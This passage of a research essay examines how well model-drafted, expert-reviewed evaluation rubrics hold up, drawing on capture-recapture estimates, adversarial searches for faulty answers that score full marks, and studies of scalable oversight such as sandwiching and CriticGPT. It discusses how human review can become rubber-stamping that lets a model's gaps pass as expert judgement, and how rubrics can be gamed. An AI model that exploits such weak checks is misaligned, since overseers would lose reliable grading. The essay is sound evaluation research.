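The simplest safeguard is to ask the expert what a good answer needs before showing them the draft. A doctor who sees only the lithium question may well start with the patient's medicines, but is more likely to anchor on back pain and ibuprofen after reading three sensible criteria about them.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the language-learning company Duolingo in which annotators decided from a short text whether the speaker had any of nine attributes, such as being a parent, elderly or vegetarian. The annotators made their own judgements before anyone considered a model's labels. The team chose this order partly because people in experiments by Choi and colleagues and by Schroeder and colleagues had moved towards a model's suggestions.

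A senior expert then reviewed selected cases where the model and the annotator disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Gao and colleagues report that models can help identify cases people overlooked. The model's work was therefore still useful after the annotators had finished, when it had less chance to influence them.

The annotators were not fully independent of a model, though. The team had earlier asked GPT-4o to look for patterns in sample sentences, and language experts worked its observations into the guidelines. The guideline for "adult", for example, grew from topics such as alcohol or a spouse to include professional, financial and civic responsibilities. The annotators and the models both used the refined guidelines, so both could easily miss a cue that the guidelines left out. A doctor who reads a model-written guide to good rubrics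 before listing criteria would have the same problem.

The main drawback is the time it takes experts. Shah and colleagues report that 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months to produce 3,108 accepted rubrics, or 17.7 minutes per rubric. At that rate, 1,000 rubrics would take about 295 hours. A team without that much expert time could ask for independent lists of criteria on a random sample of 100 tasks, which would take about 30 hours, or less if the experts wrote only the main points. This would not fix the other 900 rubrics, but it would show which kinds of criteria the drafts tend to lack.

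Writing criteria before seeing the model's draft helps experts include points they know but would otherwise not think of, but it doesn't help a doctor who has never heard of the lithium interaction.

### Estimating how many criteria nobody listed

Comparing two independent lists can also give an estimate of how many criteria are missing from both. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch and see what share of it is marked. Software engineers adapted the idea to inspections, in which several people separately check the same design or code and list the faults they find. The less their lists overlap, the more faults probably remain.

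For a rubric, let $n_1$ be the number of criteria on the expert's list, $n_2$ the number on the model's list, and $m$ the number on both. The estimated total is

$$\hat{N}=\frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the expert lists 12 criteria, the model lists 10, and 6 are on both lists. The model found half of the expert's criteria. If it also found half of everything that matters, there are 20 criteria in total. The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different criteria, so about four are on neither list.

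Now suppose the expert reads the model's draft first and again lists 12 criteria, but 9 of them are also in the draft. If 20 criteria matter, the two lists now miss seven instead of four, because the expert has added only three criteria to the draft instead of six. But the estimated total falls to about 13, and the two lists together contain 13, so almost nothing appears to be missing.

| | Expert's list | Model's list | On both | Found by either | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
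|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writes first | 12 | 10 | 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Expert sees the draft first | 12 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 13.3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| Expert writes first, but half the criteria are obscure | 11 | 11 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 14.2 | 0.7 | 6.5 |

The last row shows a problem that remains even when the expert writes first. The formula assumes that every criterion is equally easy to find. Here, 10 of the 20 criteria are obvious, and the expert and the model each have a 90% chance of listing any one of them. For the other 10, which are obscure, the chance is only 20%. Using the averages, the formula estimates that less than one criterion is missing, but the true figure is six or seven. The lithium warning would probably be among the obscure ones.

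A high estimate of missed criteria is therefore a reason to worry, but a low one is weak evidence that a rubric is complete. The lists must also be independent from the start. If the model drafts its list from the expert's reference answer, as in XpertBench, the lists will overlap too much even if the expert never sees the draft.

Irrelevant criteria, by contrast, raise the estimate. If three of the model's four unmatched criteria are irrelevant, the model's list should count as 7 criteria instead of 10. The estimated total then falls to 14, with only one criterion missing from both lists. Before doing the calculation, someone has to remove the irrelevant criteria and decide whether differently worded criteria are the same.

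The estimate is also imprecise for a single task. With lists this short, its standard error is about three criteria, so anywhere from zero to nine could plausibly be missing. Averaging over 100 tasks would reduce the random error to about 0.3 but would not remove the bias from obscure criteria. RubricBench's two annotators worked independently, so their unmerged lists would be enough to try the method.

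### Drafting with several models

Adding a second or third drafting model helps if the models miss different criteria. Suppose each of three models omits 40% of the criteria. Together they would miss about 6.4% if their omissions were independent, but still 40% if they all omitted the same ones.

Models from different companies seem to share some gaps, but probably not all of them. Suppose three models all miss the same 30 of every 100 criteria, and each misses another 10 at random. Their combined drafts would still miss about 30, and a fourth model with the same shared gaps would add almost nothing.

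Results on KWBench, whose rubrics come from at least three drafting models, hint at how much models' failures differ. Maloo found that the best model tested passed 27.9% of the tasks, while 50.7% were passed by at least one of the top eight. Of the tasks that either of the two best models passed, only 31.7% were passed by both. But all eight models failed the same 110 tasks.

This evidence comes from models answering tasks, not drafting rubrics. Each task has five mandatory criteria, so two models can fail it for different reasons, and some of the variation is luck. Still, the evidence suggests that using several drafters would fill some gaps but leave many that all the drafters share.

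A cheaper method is to combine several drafts from the same model. Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write five draft rubrics for each task and combined all the criteria. The correlation between the model rubric's ranking of answers and an expert rubric's ranking rose from 0.364 with one draft to 0.402 with all five. But the combined rubrics averaged 103 criteria instead of 21, so a reviewer would have about five times as much to read. When the team used models to remove duplicates, the models either deleted distinct criteria or left duplicates in.

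The gain from combining all five drafts may come mainly from averaging rather than better coverage. Points that appear in several drafts count several times, which evens out odd weights in any one draft. In a separate step, the team took one draft and added only the criteria from the other four that seemed to fill a gap. This added about three criteria per rubric, but the correlation did not improve (0.362).

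### Using disagreement between judges

A team can also have several models grade with the same rubric and treat disagreement as a sign that a criterion needs work. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on news summaries, medical conversations from HealthBench and everyday dialogue. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most and, as a control, an equal number of other criteria.

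On the news summaries, the judges agreed with each other more after the edits. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among several raters where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.069 higher than with the original rubric. It was also 0.074 higher than with the control edits, so the gain depended on choosing the disputed criteria. But the judges' ratings came no closer to those of the human experts. The correlation between the two changed by −0.007, with a plausible range of −0.037 to 0.021.

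On HealthBench, agreement between the judges did not improve, and their agreement with physicians' verdicts fell by 0.023, a drop that could be due to chance after correcting for the study's nine comparisons. The dialogue results also showed no clear effect on agreement with people.

The method is cheap, at $237 for all 129,770 requests. But judges can disagree only about criteria that are in the rubric, and the rewriting instructions did not allow new requirements. In the lithium example, all five judges would agree that answer A meets the three drafted criteria.

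Disagreement between judges could reveal that a vague criterion leaves something out. If the draft included "mentions relevant drug interactions", a judge that took lithium into account would fail answer A, and one that didn't would pass it. Naming lithium in the criterion would make the judges agree. Narrowing the criterion to a well-known interaction with another drug would too, but only the first change would bring their grades closer to doctors'. This may partly explain why more agreement between judges did not mean better agreement with people.

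### Testing a rubric on answers an expert has ranked

Shah and colleagues made their clinicians' rubrics pass a test before accepting them. For each appointment, a clinician read three to five notes written by different configurations of the software and picked the best and the worst. The clinician then wrote the rubric, and a model scored both notes with it three times. The rubric passed if

$$\min(b_1,b_2,b_3)>\max(w_1,w_2,w_3)$$

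where $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are the best note's three scores and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the worst note's. The lowest score for the best note had to be higher than the highest score for the worst one. Of the 5,797 rubrics that clinicians created, 3,060 passed. Shah and colleagues do not report how many failed because a criterion was missing, and some of the failures may be early versions of rubrics that later passed.

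This test would reject the lithium draft if the doctor had seen answers A and B. The doctor would prefer B because it contains the warning, but under the draft A scores 100% and B scores 70%. The doctor only has to recognise the warning as important when reading it, without having to recall the interaction first. The test also takes little extra effort, because the doctor reads a few answers and a model does the rest.

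But this test works only if at least one answer contains the missing point. All the notes came from versions of the same software, so they may all have omitted the same points. The test can also be too easy. If the doctor had compared B with an answer that met none of the drafted criteria, the draft rubric would have scored them 70% and 0% and passed, even though it lacked the lithium warning. The median gap between the best and worst notes was 83 points, so many of the comparisons were probably about as easy. A stricter test would require the rubric to rank the two best answers correctly, though clinicians already found it hard to separate notes of similar quality.

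The clinicians had also read the notes before writing their rubrics. A rubric can pass because it fits those particular notes, so other notes from the same appointment would be a fairer test.

The team did not apply the rule to the rubrics o3 wrote. That would have been a useful check, since the clinicians had already chosen the best and worst notes. Each failure would have given a reviewer a specific pair of notes that the rubric ranked wrongly.

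### Comparing answers without a ranking

Hasanbeig and colleagues look for differences between answers without asking an expert to rank them. In their method, RubricCraft, one model grades several attempts at a task and cites evidence for each verdict, another lists differences between the attempts that no criterion covers, and a third repairs the rubric. The cycle repeats until the rubric passes or the round limit is reached.

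In a run with a single attempt at each of 321 spreadsheet tasks, the software used an average of 13.9 model requests per task. It accepted 80% of the initial rubrics without repair and 99% after at most two repairs. These rates are weak evidence that the rubrics were complete, because in a later run with attempts from three models, 20 of the 29 rubrics that the software repaired were ones it had accepted when given only a single attempt.

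The software also accepts a rubric with a remaining fault if the fault changes the grade by less than 0.8 points out of 4, or 20%. The missing lithium warning changes answer A's score by 50 percentage points, so it would exceed that limit. In a longer rubric with 60 points of other criteria, an answer that omitted the same 10-point warning but met every other criterion would still score 86%, so the software could accept the rubric without the warning.

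Repairs can also loosen a rubric. Rubrics passed 40.6% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong spreadsheets after the three-model repairs, up from 32.7% before. Part of the increase may come from errors in the benchmark's reference solutions, and part from the harmful repairs described earlier. A specialist who can check only some of the changes should start with those that relax or remove a requirement.

RubricCraft cannot find a missing criterion that every attempt fails, such as the lithium warning if no model mentions it.

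### Searching for a bad answer that scores well

One way to find a missing criterion is to write an answer that meets every existing criterion but still has a serious fault. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write such answers. For example, if a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A separate judge confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if it lowers the faulty answer's score and a reviewing model approves it. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row produce no change.

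The team measured how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score, averaged over nine sets of answer pairs. They also tested simpler versions of the method.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Draft alone | 70.1% |
| A model describes possible faults but writes no answer | 71.7% |
| A model writes an answer that meets the rubric, with no deliberate fault | 72.8% |
| A model writes a deliberately faulty answer, and a judge confirms the fault | 77.1% |

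Writing out a faulty answer and confirming the fault helped by seven points, while describing possible faults, which is close to asking a model what its rubric lacks, helped by less than two. People may also do better with a written answer to examine, since a doctor may find it easier to spot what is wrong with a finished reply than to spot a gap in a list.

The number of criteria barely changed. On one group of tests, it rose from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria per rubric while accuracy improved. Many of the improvements therefore probably came from making vague criteria specific rather than adding new ones.

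In the main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the drafts, the faulty answers and the repairs, and judged the faults. A model without information about the lithium interaction would miss the problem with answer A in all of these roles. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can end up in the revised rubric. They suggest stronger checks, and one option would be to have a specialist do the judging.

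Tkachenko and colleagues use a similar search in Rubricon. They also use the opposite search described earlier, in which a reviewing model looks for gaps in an answer written to meet the whole rubric. The table shows the effect of each step, averaged over four benchmarks.

| After this step | Correlation with experts' rubrics | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
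| Add criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Check against the task's explicit requirements | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Search for bad answers that pass | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Search for gaps in a good answer | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Remove misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Looking for bad answers helped more than looking for gaps in good ones, but it came first, so it may have found some omissions that the other search would also have found. The check against explicit requirements did not help on average, which fits RubricBench's finding that drafts usually cover explicit requirements and miss implicit ones.

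Adding criteria does not always improve a rubric. In one HealthBench case, about a friend with throat swelling after eating peanuts, it lowered the correlation from 0.613 to 0.420. The team's software therefore removes criteria that weak answers can satisfy, or that a weaker model's answers meet noticeably more often than a stronger model's.

Comparing the two models' answers is usually sensible, but it can remove a criterion that should be kept. If the stronger model never mentions lithium and the weaker one sometimes does, the software would treat the criterion for a lithium warning as misleading and delete it.

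The method needs no specialist, but it uses a lot of computing. The team scored eight sample answers three times on every criterion of all five drafts, or about 2,500 verdicts per task before any additions. These figures also come from the developers.

A doctor could do the review instead of a model. The doctor would read the patient's question and an answer that scores 100% on the draft rubric (answer A in the lithium example), then say what is missing before sending it. This is close to a doctor's ordinary work, but Tkachenko and colleagues did not test it.

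They also had a model compare answers with an expert's reference answer and turn the differences into criteria. The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, even when other answers were equally good. A reference answer can reveal a missing criterion, but someone has to decide whether each point in it is essential.

### Removing criteria on purpose

The deletion test proposed earlier for interpreting edit logs has a team remove criteria and count how many its reviewers restore. Software engineers already do something similar in mutation analysis, where they plant faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them. Hasanbeig and colleagues cite evidence that tests which catch more planted faults also tend to catch more real ones. This may not hold for rubrics, because deleted criteria are probably easier to notice than those that both model and expert missed.

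Deleting criteria adds little work, because the team can use drafts that experts would review anyway and put back any criteria the experts do not restore. Measuring each reviewer separately takes more work. If a reviewer restores about a quarter of 30 deleted criteria, the standard error is 8 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish this reviewer from one who restores most of them, but not from one who restores a third.

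Some of the deleted criteria should be obvious from the task, such as a missing column in a slide, and others should need specialist knowledge, such as the lithium warning. If the test contained equal numbers of each, reviewers who restored 80% of the obvious criteria and 10% of the specialised ones would average 45%, which would hide how rarely they restored the specialised ones.

A team could also add a few wrong criteria to the same drafts. If reviewers strike out 90% of the wrong criteria but restore only 25% of those the team deleted, their approval is good evidence that the listed criteria are correct but poor evidence that the list is complete.

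The same test could compare the other safeguards. The published results don't show which safeguard finds the most omissions because they use different measures, including correlation with experts' rubrics, accuracy on pairs of answers and coverage of a benchmark's required fixes. Researchers could take rubrics that physicians wrote without a model, delete one important criterion from each, and count how often each safeguard restores it. The rubrics would need to be unpublished, because a model that had seen them in training might restore the criterion from memory.

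## Whether expert approval of a model's draft counts as human oversight

Expert review of a model's draft counts as oversight only if the expert could have caught what the model got wrong. Nearly every project described so far can truthfully say that experts reviewed its rubrics, but that would be true whether a doctor listed the main points before seeing a draft or just clicked to accept each of eleven criteria.

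On what might be called the assistance view, drafting is a form of AI-assisted evaluation. The model proposes a broad list of criteria and the expert judges them, so limited expert time covers more tasks. Tkachenko and colleagues, who want experts to review every rubric their method generates, hold a version of this view. On the laundering view, an expert's approval leads people to treat the model's list as a doctor's standard, although it still has the model's gaps.

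The term "scalable oversight" makes the dispute less clear. Researchers mostly use it for methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but "scalable" can also mean covering a large number of cases. For that reason, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer "amplified oversight" in *Human-AI Complementarity*. A doctor can probably approve many more rubrics than they could write, so model drafting lets them cover more cases. That does not show that they can catch the errors of a model that knows more than they do.

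### Evidence that models help people find faults

The best-known support for the assistance view comes from code review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out faults in code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs so they would know what there was to find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

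On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors working with CriticGPT wrote substantially more complete critiques than contractors working alone. CriticGPT alone reported far more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people did, and the human-model teams fell in between. The assistance view describes this division of labour, in which the model raises problems that people overlook and people remove its false claims.

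However, the teams' critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. The contractors started with a form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments, and they kept or deleted comments more often than they added new ones. Rubric reviewers behave similarly, removing far more than they add. The study therefore supports using reviewers to remove a model's mistakes, but not to add what the model missed.

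Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested whether people can get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do. They used sandwiching, a design Cotra proposed in 2021, in which the model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of experts. The participants use the model to do a task as well as they can without expert help, and the researchers then compare the results with the experts' standard. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model, and clinicians judge the result only at the end.

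Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions instead, so they could score the answers without experts. The questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question. They could chat with an Anthropic model as they worked.

| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
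|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of assisted participants | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assisted participants beat both the model and their own unaided scores by wide margins. But only four participants per task remained after the team excluded one person from each group who had done far better than the rest without help. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which a doctor reviewing a new rubric does not. Their confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help, slightly more than their accuracy justified.

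Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias* and offered a less encouraging explanation. On MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never spots a flaw in the model's reasoning, but its advantage shrinks as models learn to answer more of the questions people can answer.

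Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 people, using questions that most participants could not answer, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Each person received four questions with two possible answers each. The model's initial answer was right on three of the four, and participants knew that it was usually right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have reached 75% by accepting its initial answer every time. Reading arguments for both answers first helped people when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

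A reviewed rubric should likewise be better than the unreviewed draft, not just better than what the reviewer could have written alone. Shi and colleagues' edited rubrics for code patches were better than the drafts, mainly because the reviewers removed unnecessary requirements.

### Showing evidence instead of conclusions

How people and AI divide the work also matters. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked people to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker. Using people's votes for those sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

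The team then tried nine kinds of assistance on the difficult sentences. People who saw the fact-checker's verdicts along with its reasoning or confidence did worse than unaided people on the sentences it had got wrong. People who saw only its search results and quotations did better than unaided people where it was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar risk. On the items where the model was least confident, people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

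A draft rubric is a list of conclusions about what matters. Based on Jain and colleagues' result, a team could instead have the model retrieve passages from drug labels and clinical guidelines, and let the doctor write the criteria. A passage on lithium and painkillers would give the doctor the relevant fact without implying that a list of criteria was complete.

The benefit may not last, though. After the raters had practised, their unaided accuracy rose to 82.7%, and seeing the evidence no longer helped. Seeing the full output, with verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than unaided raters. Specialists who review rubrics every day may resemble these practised raters more than new ones.

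A team might also copy the division of work and send experts only the rubrics that the drafting model marks as low-confidence. That could catch doubtful criteria, but the model cannot flag a criterion it never generated.

### A critique and a draft come at different times

A model's draft comes before a person has made a judgement, but its critique can come after. McAleese and colleagues tested critiques on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had already rated flawless. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors looked at the answer again with its critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, 6% received similarly poor ratings. The comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some contractors may have accepted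 false complaints. Still, the critiques seem to have revealed problems that the independent first judgement had missed.

A rubric project could use the same order, with the doctor writing the criteria and the model then suggesting what is missing. If the doctor forgot lithium and the model suggested it, the doctor would only have to recognise that it belonged in the rubric.

Suppose a doctor and a model, working separately, would each list 60% of the criteria that matter, and that their omissions are independent. Together their lists would cover 84%. If the doctor instead reviews the model's draft and notices one in five of the missing criteria, the rubric covers 68%, only 8 points more than the draft. Real lists overlap more than independent ones, so having the doctor write a list before seeing the draft would add less than this example suggests, and it takes longer than reviewing.

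A missing criterion also does more damage than a bug missed in one code review, because it affects the grade of every answer the rubric scores, not just one. The code reviewers could also run the program to look for faults, but a doctor reviewing a list of criteria has no equivalent test.

Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations did worse on decisions but better on creating content. Writing a rubric is creating content, so a model's help could well improve it. But if the expert mainly uses the interface to accept or reject each criterion, the work becomes a series of decisions.

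### Writing every rubric by hand

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI systems that search the web and write long reports, used no model drafts for its rubrics. One person wrote each task and its criteria, a second reviewed them and worked with the first on revisions, and a third made final adjustments. The team at Scale AI said they did this to avoid anchoring people to a model's draft, and they criticised another benchmark, LiveResearchBench, for using model-written rubrics that people only reviewed.

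The work took more than 2,800 hours for 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per task. At that rate, XpertBench's 1,346 tasks would have taken about 37,000 hours. The hourly rate includes writing the tasks, so the rubrics alone would take less time, but it explains why few projects work this way.

Sharma and colleagues did not compare their rubrics with reviewed model drafts, so they did not measure how much anchoring they avoided. Their second and third experts may also have anchored on the first expert's list. They define an expert as someone with a strong background in science or technology who is skilled at designing tasks, not as a specialist in each topic, so an expert could miss a drug interaction that a good model could identify.

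One advantage of human drafts is that their gaps vary from rubric to rubric, because different authors forget different things. A single model may leave the same point out of every rubric it drafts. McAleese and colleagues raise a similar concern about their critic models, which may remove some human biases but introduce new ones. They warn that if the new biases are consistent, they may make training on people's ratings less effective.

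Dietz, in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, argues against approval in a related setting, where a model grades an answer and a person confirms or corrects the grade. Dietz cites a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which seeing the system's judgment first usually led people to agree with it, even when it was wrong. Dietz calls uncritical approval the rubber-stamp effect, and says that feeding such corrections back to the model contaminates the signal meant to improve it. Baichuan-M2's rubric generator could have this problem, because it learned from model-written criteria that experts had selected.

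But Dietz also objects to leaving experts without support, because people who grade long answers alone interpret criteria differently and change their standards as they go. Dietz proposes that people decide which information matters and that a model look for it in large amounts of text. Model-drafted rubrics largely reverse this division, since the model decides what matters and the expert checks its list.

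### How much an approval is worth

The two views partly disagree about how much an approval tells anyone. Suppose a share $q$ of drafts lack an important criterion, and reviewers notice and fill the gap with probability $p$. Among the rubrics that reviewers approve without adding anything, the share that still have the gap is

$$\frac{q(1-p)}{1-qp}$$

If half of the drafts have a gap and reviewers notice and reject one in five of those, approval lowers the chance of a gap only from 50% to 44%. If they notice and reject nine in ten, the chance falls to 9%, and approval is strong evidence that a rubric has no gap.

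The same formula applies to wrong criteria, probably with a much higher $p$.

### How model-drafted rubrics come to look expert-written

Liu and colleagues mention the model-written drafts in the rubric design section of *Xpertbench*, but they credit only experts in the abstract and introduction. They call their rubrics "expert-anchored" and warn that judging models against AI-generated criteria may reward resemblance to the judge's training data instead of professional merit.

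Chen and colleagues' survey lists XpertBench under "human expert construction", next to two benchmarks whose criteria experts wrote without a language model's help. The survey has a separate category for rubrics that people and models write together. That category includes Shi and colleagues' rubrics for code patches, which Gemini drafted and developers edited, much as experts edited XpertBench's model-drafted rubrics. Anyone who relied on XpertBench's abstract and introduction could easily misclassify it this way.

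The mistake matters if researchers use such rubrics to evaluate drafts. Suppose 20 criteria matter for a task, the model's draft contains 10 of them, and the reviewer adds one. Another team treats the resulting 11 criteria as an expert-written reference rubric and tests a new draft from the same model against it. If the new draft contains the same 10 criteria, its rubric recall is 10/11, or 91%, because the reference was built from the model's own list, even though the draft covers only half of the criteria that matter.

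Sharma and colleagues use a better way of labelling in their comparison of benchmarks, with one label for whether people wrote the rubrics and another for whether experts curated the benchmark. They mark LiveResearchBench as expert-curated, but not as having human-written rubrics.

### What a project should disclose

The phrase "model-drafted and expert-reviewed" is short enough for an abstract and would have prevented the XpertBench error, but readers need more detail to judge the review itself.

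| What the project publishes | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| The drafter's name and version, and the material it received | Whether the tested models or the judge belong to the same family |
| The reviewers' qualifications and the time they spent per rubric | Whether they knew the subject and had time to think |
| Whether reviewers listed their own criteria before seeing the draft | How independent their judgement was |
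| Criteria kept, changed, removed and added, for each reviewer | Whether one person made most of the additions |
| How many deliberately deleted criteria reviewers restored | How far their approval is evidence of completeness |
| The origin of each criterion, in the released data | Whether scores differ between drafted and expert-written criteria |

A project could report most of this in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "A model drafted all 500 rubrics from the questions and reference answers. Twelve cardiologists reviewed them, spending a median of nine minutes on each. They removed 11% of the criteria, added 1%, and restored 24 of the 100 criteria that we had deleted as a test." Readers would learn far more from this than from "expert-validated", and the review software already logs much of the information.

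Recording the origin of each criterion in the data helps most when other teams reuse a rubric, because they may copy the file without reading the paper. It also lets them score a model on the experts' additions alone. A different score on those additions would not prove that the draft favoured the model, since experts may add harder or easier points than the drafter does.

### When each view is right

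The assistance view is right when reviewers have some way to find out what the draft lacks, such as the source document, a list of requirements in the task, or criteria they wrote beforehand. It also holds for incorrect criteria in the draft, and often for rubrics used to train a weak model.

The laundering view is right when the reviewer relies mainly on the draft to decide what matters, as a doctor would with only a few minutes, no other material and no list of their own. If the project then calls the rubric expert-written, it claims a kind of knowledge that the process didn't use.

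Both problems are harder when the model knows more than the reviewer. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people and AI working together typically did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer may approve a criterion without being able to judge it, or strike out a correct one. For example, if the model includes a newly discovered drug interaction that a doctor reviewing the rubric has never heard of, the doctor may delete it as an error and make the rubric worse.

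*Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites evidence that AI can improve people's work in familiar areas while making failures more common near the limits of their expertise. A family doctor, for example, may review a rubric for back pain well but be a poor check on what it says about lithium. Projects should therefore match reviewers to the specific topic, not just to the field.

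Better drafting models do not solve the problem. Tkachenko and colleagues expect their rubrics to improve as models do, but they expect the flaws in models' answers to become subtler. A reviewer would then have fewer gaps to find in a rubric, and the remaining ones would be harder to notice.

A sandwiching experiment could show where a reviewer stops improving a model's draft. Family doctors would review the model's draft rubrics on a specialist topic, and specialists who had not seen the drafts would write reference rubrics. The team would then compare the drafts from before and after the review with the specialists' rubrics. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) already extends sandwiching from multiple-choice questions to documents that set out what a software product should do. These are closer to rubrics, because the person has to work out what they want as well as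 judge what the model wrote.

Even a reviewer who knows less than the drafter can ask for a source for each criterion, check that the source supports it, and decide how much the criterion should count. The surgeon in CLR-voyance who wanted exhaustive answers and the family doctor who wanted fewer low-value tests disagreed about priorities, and a model with more medical knowledge could not settle that for them. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the better judges of human preferences. Expert approval can therefore still be meaningful as a decision about priorities when it is no longer good evidence that the list of criteria is complete.
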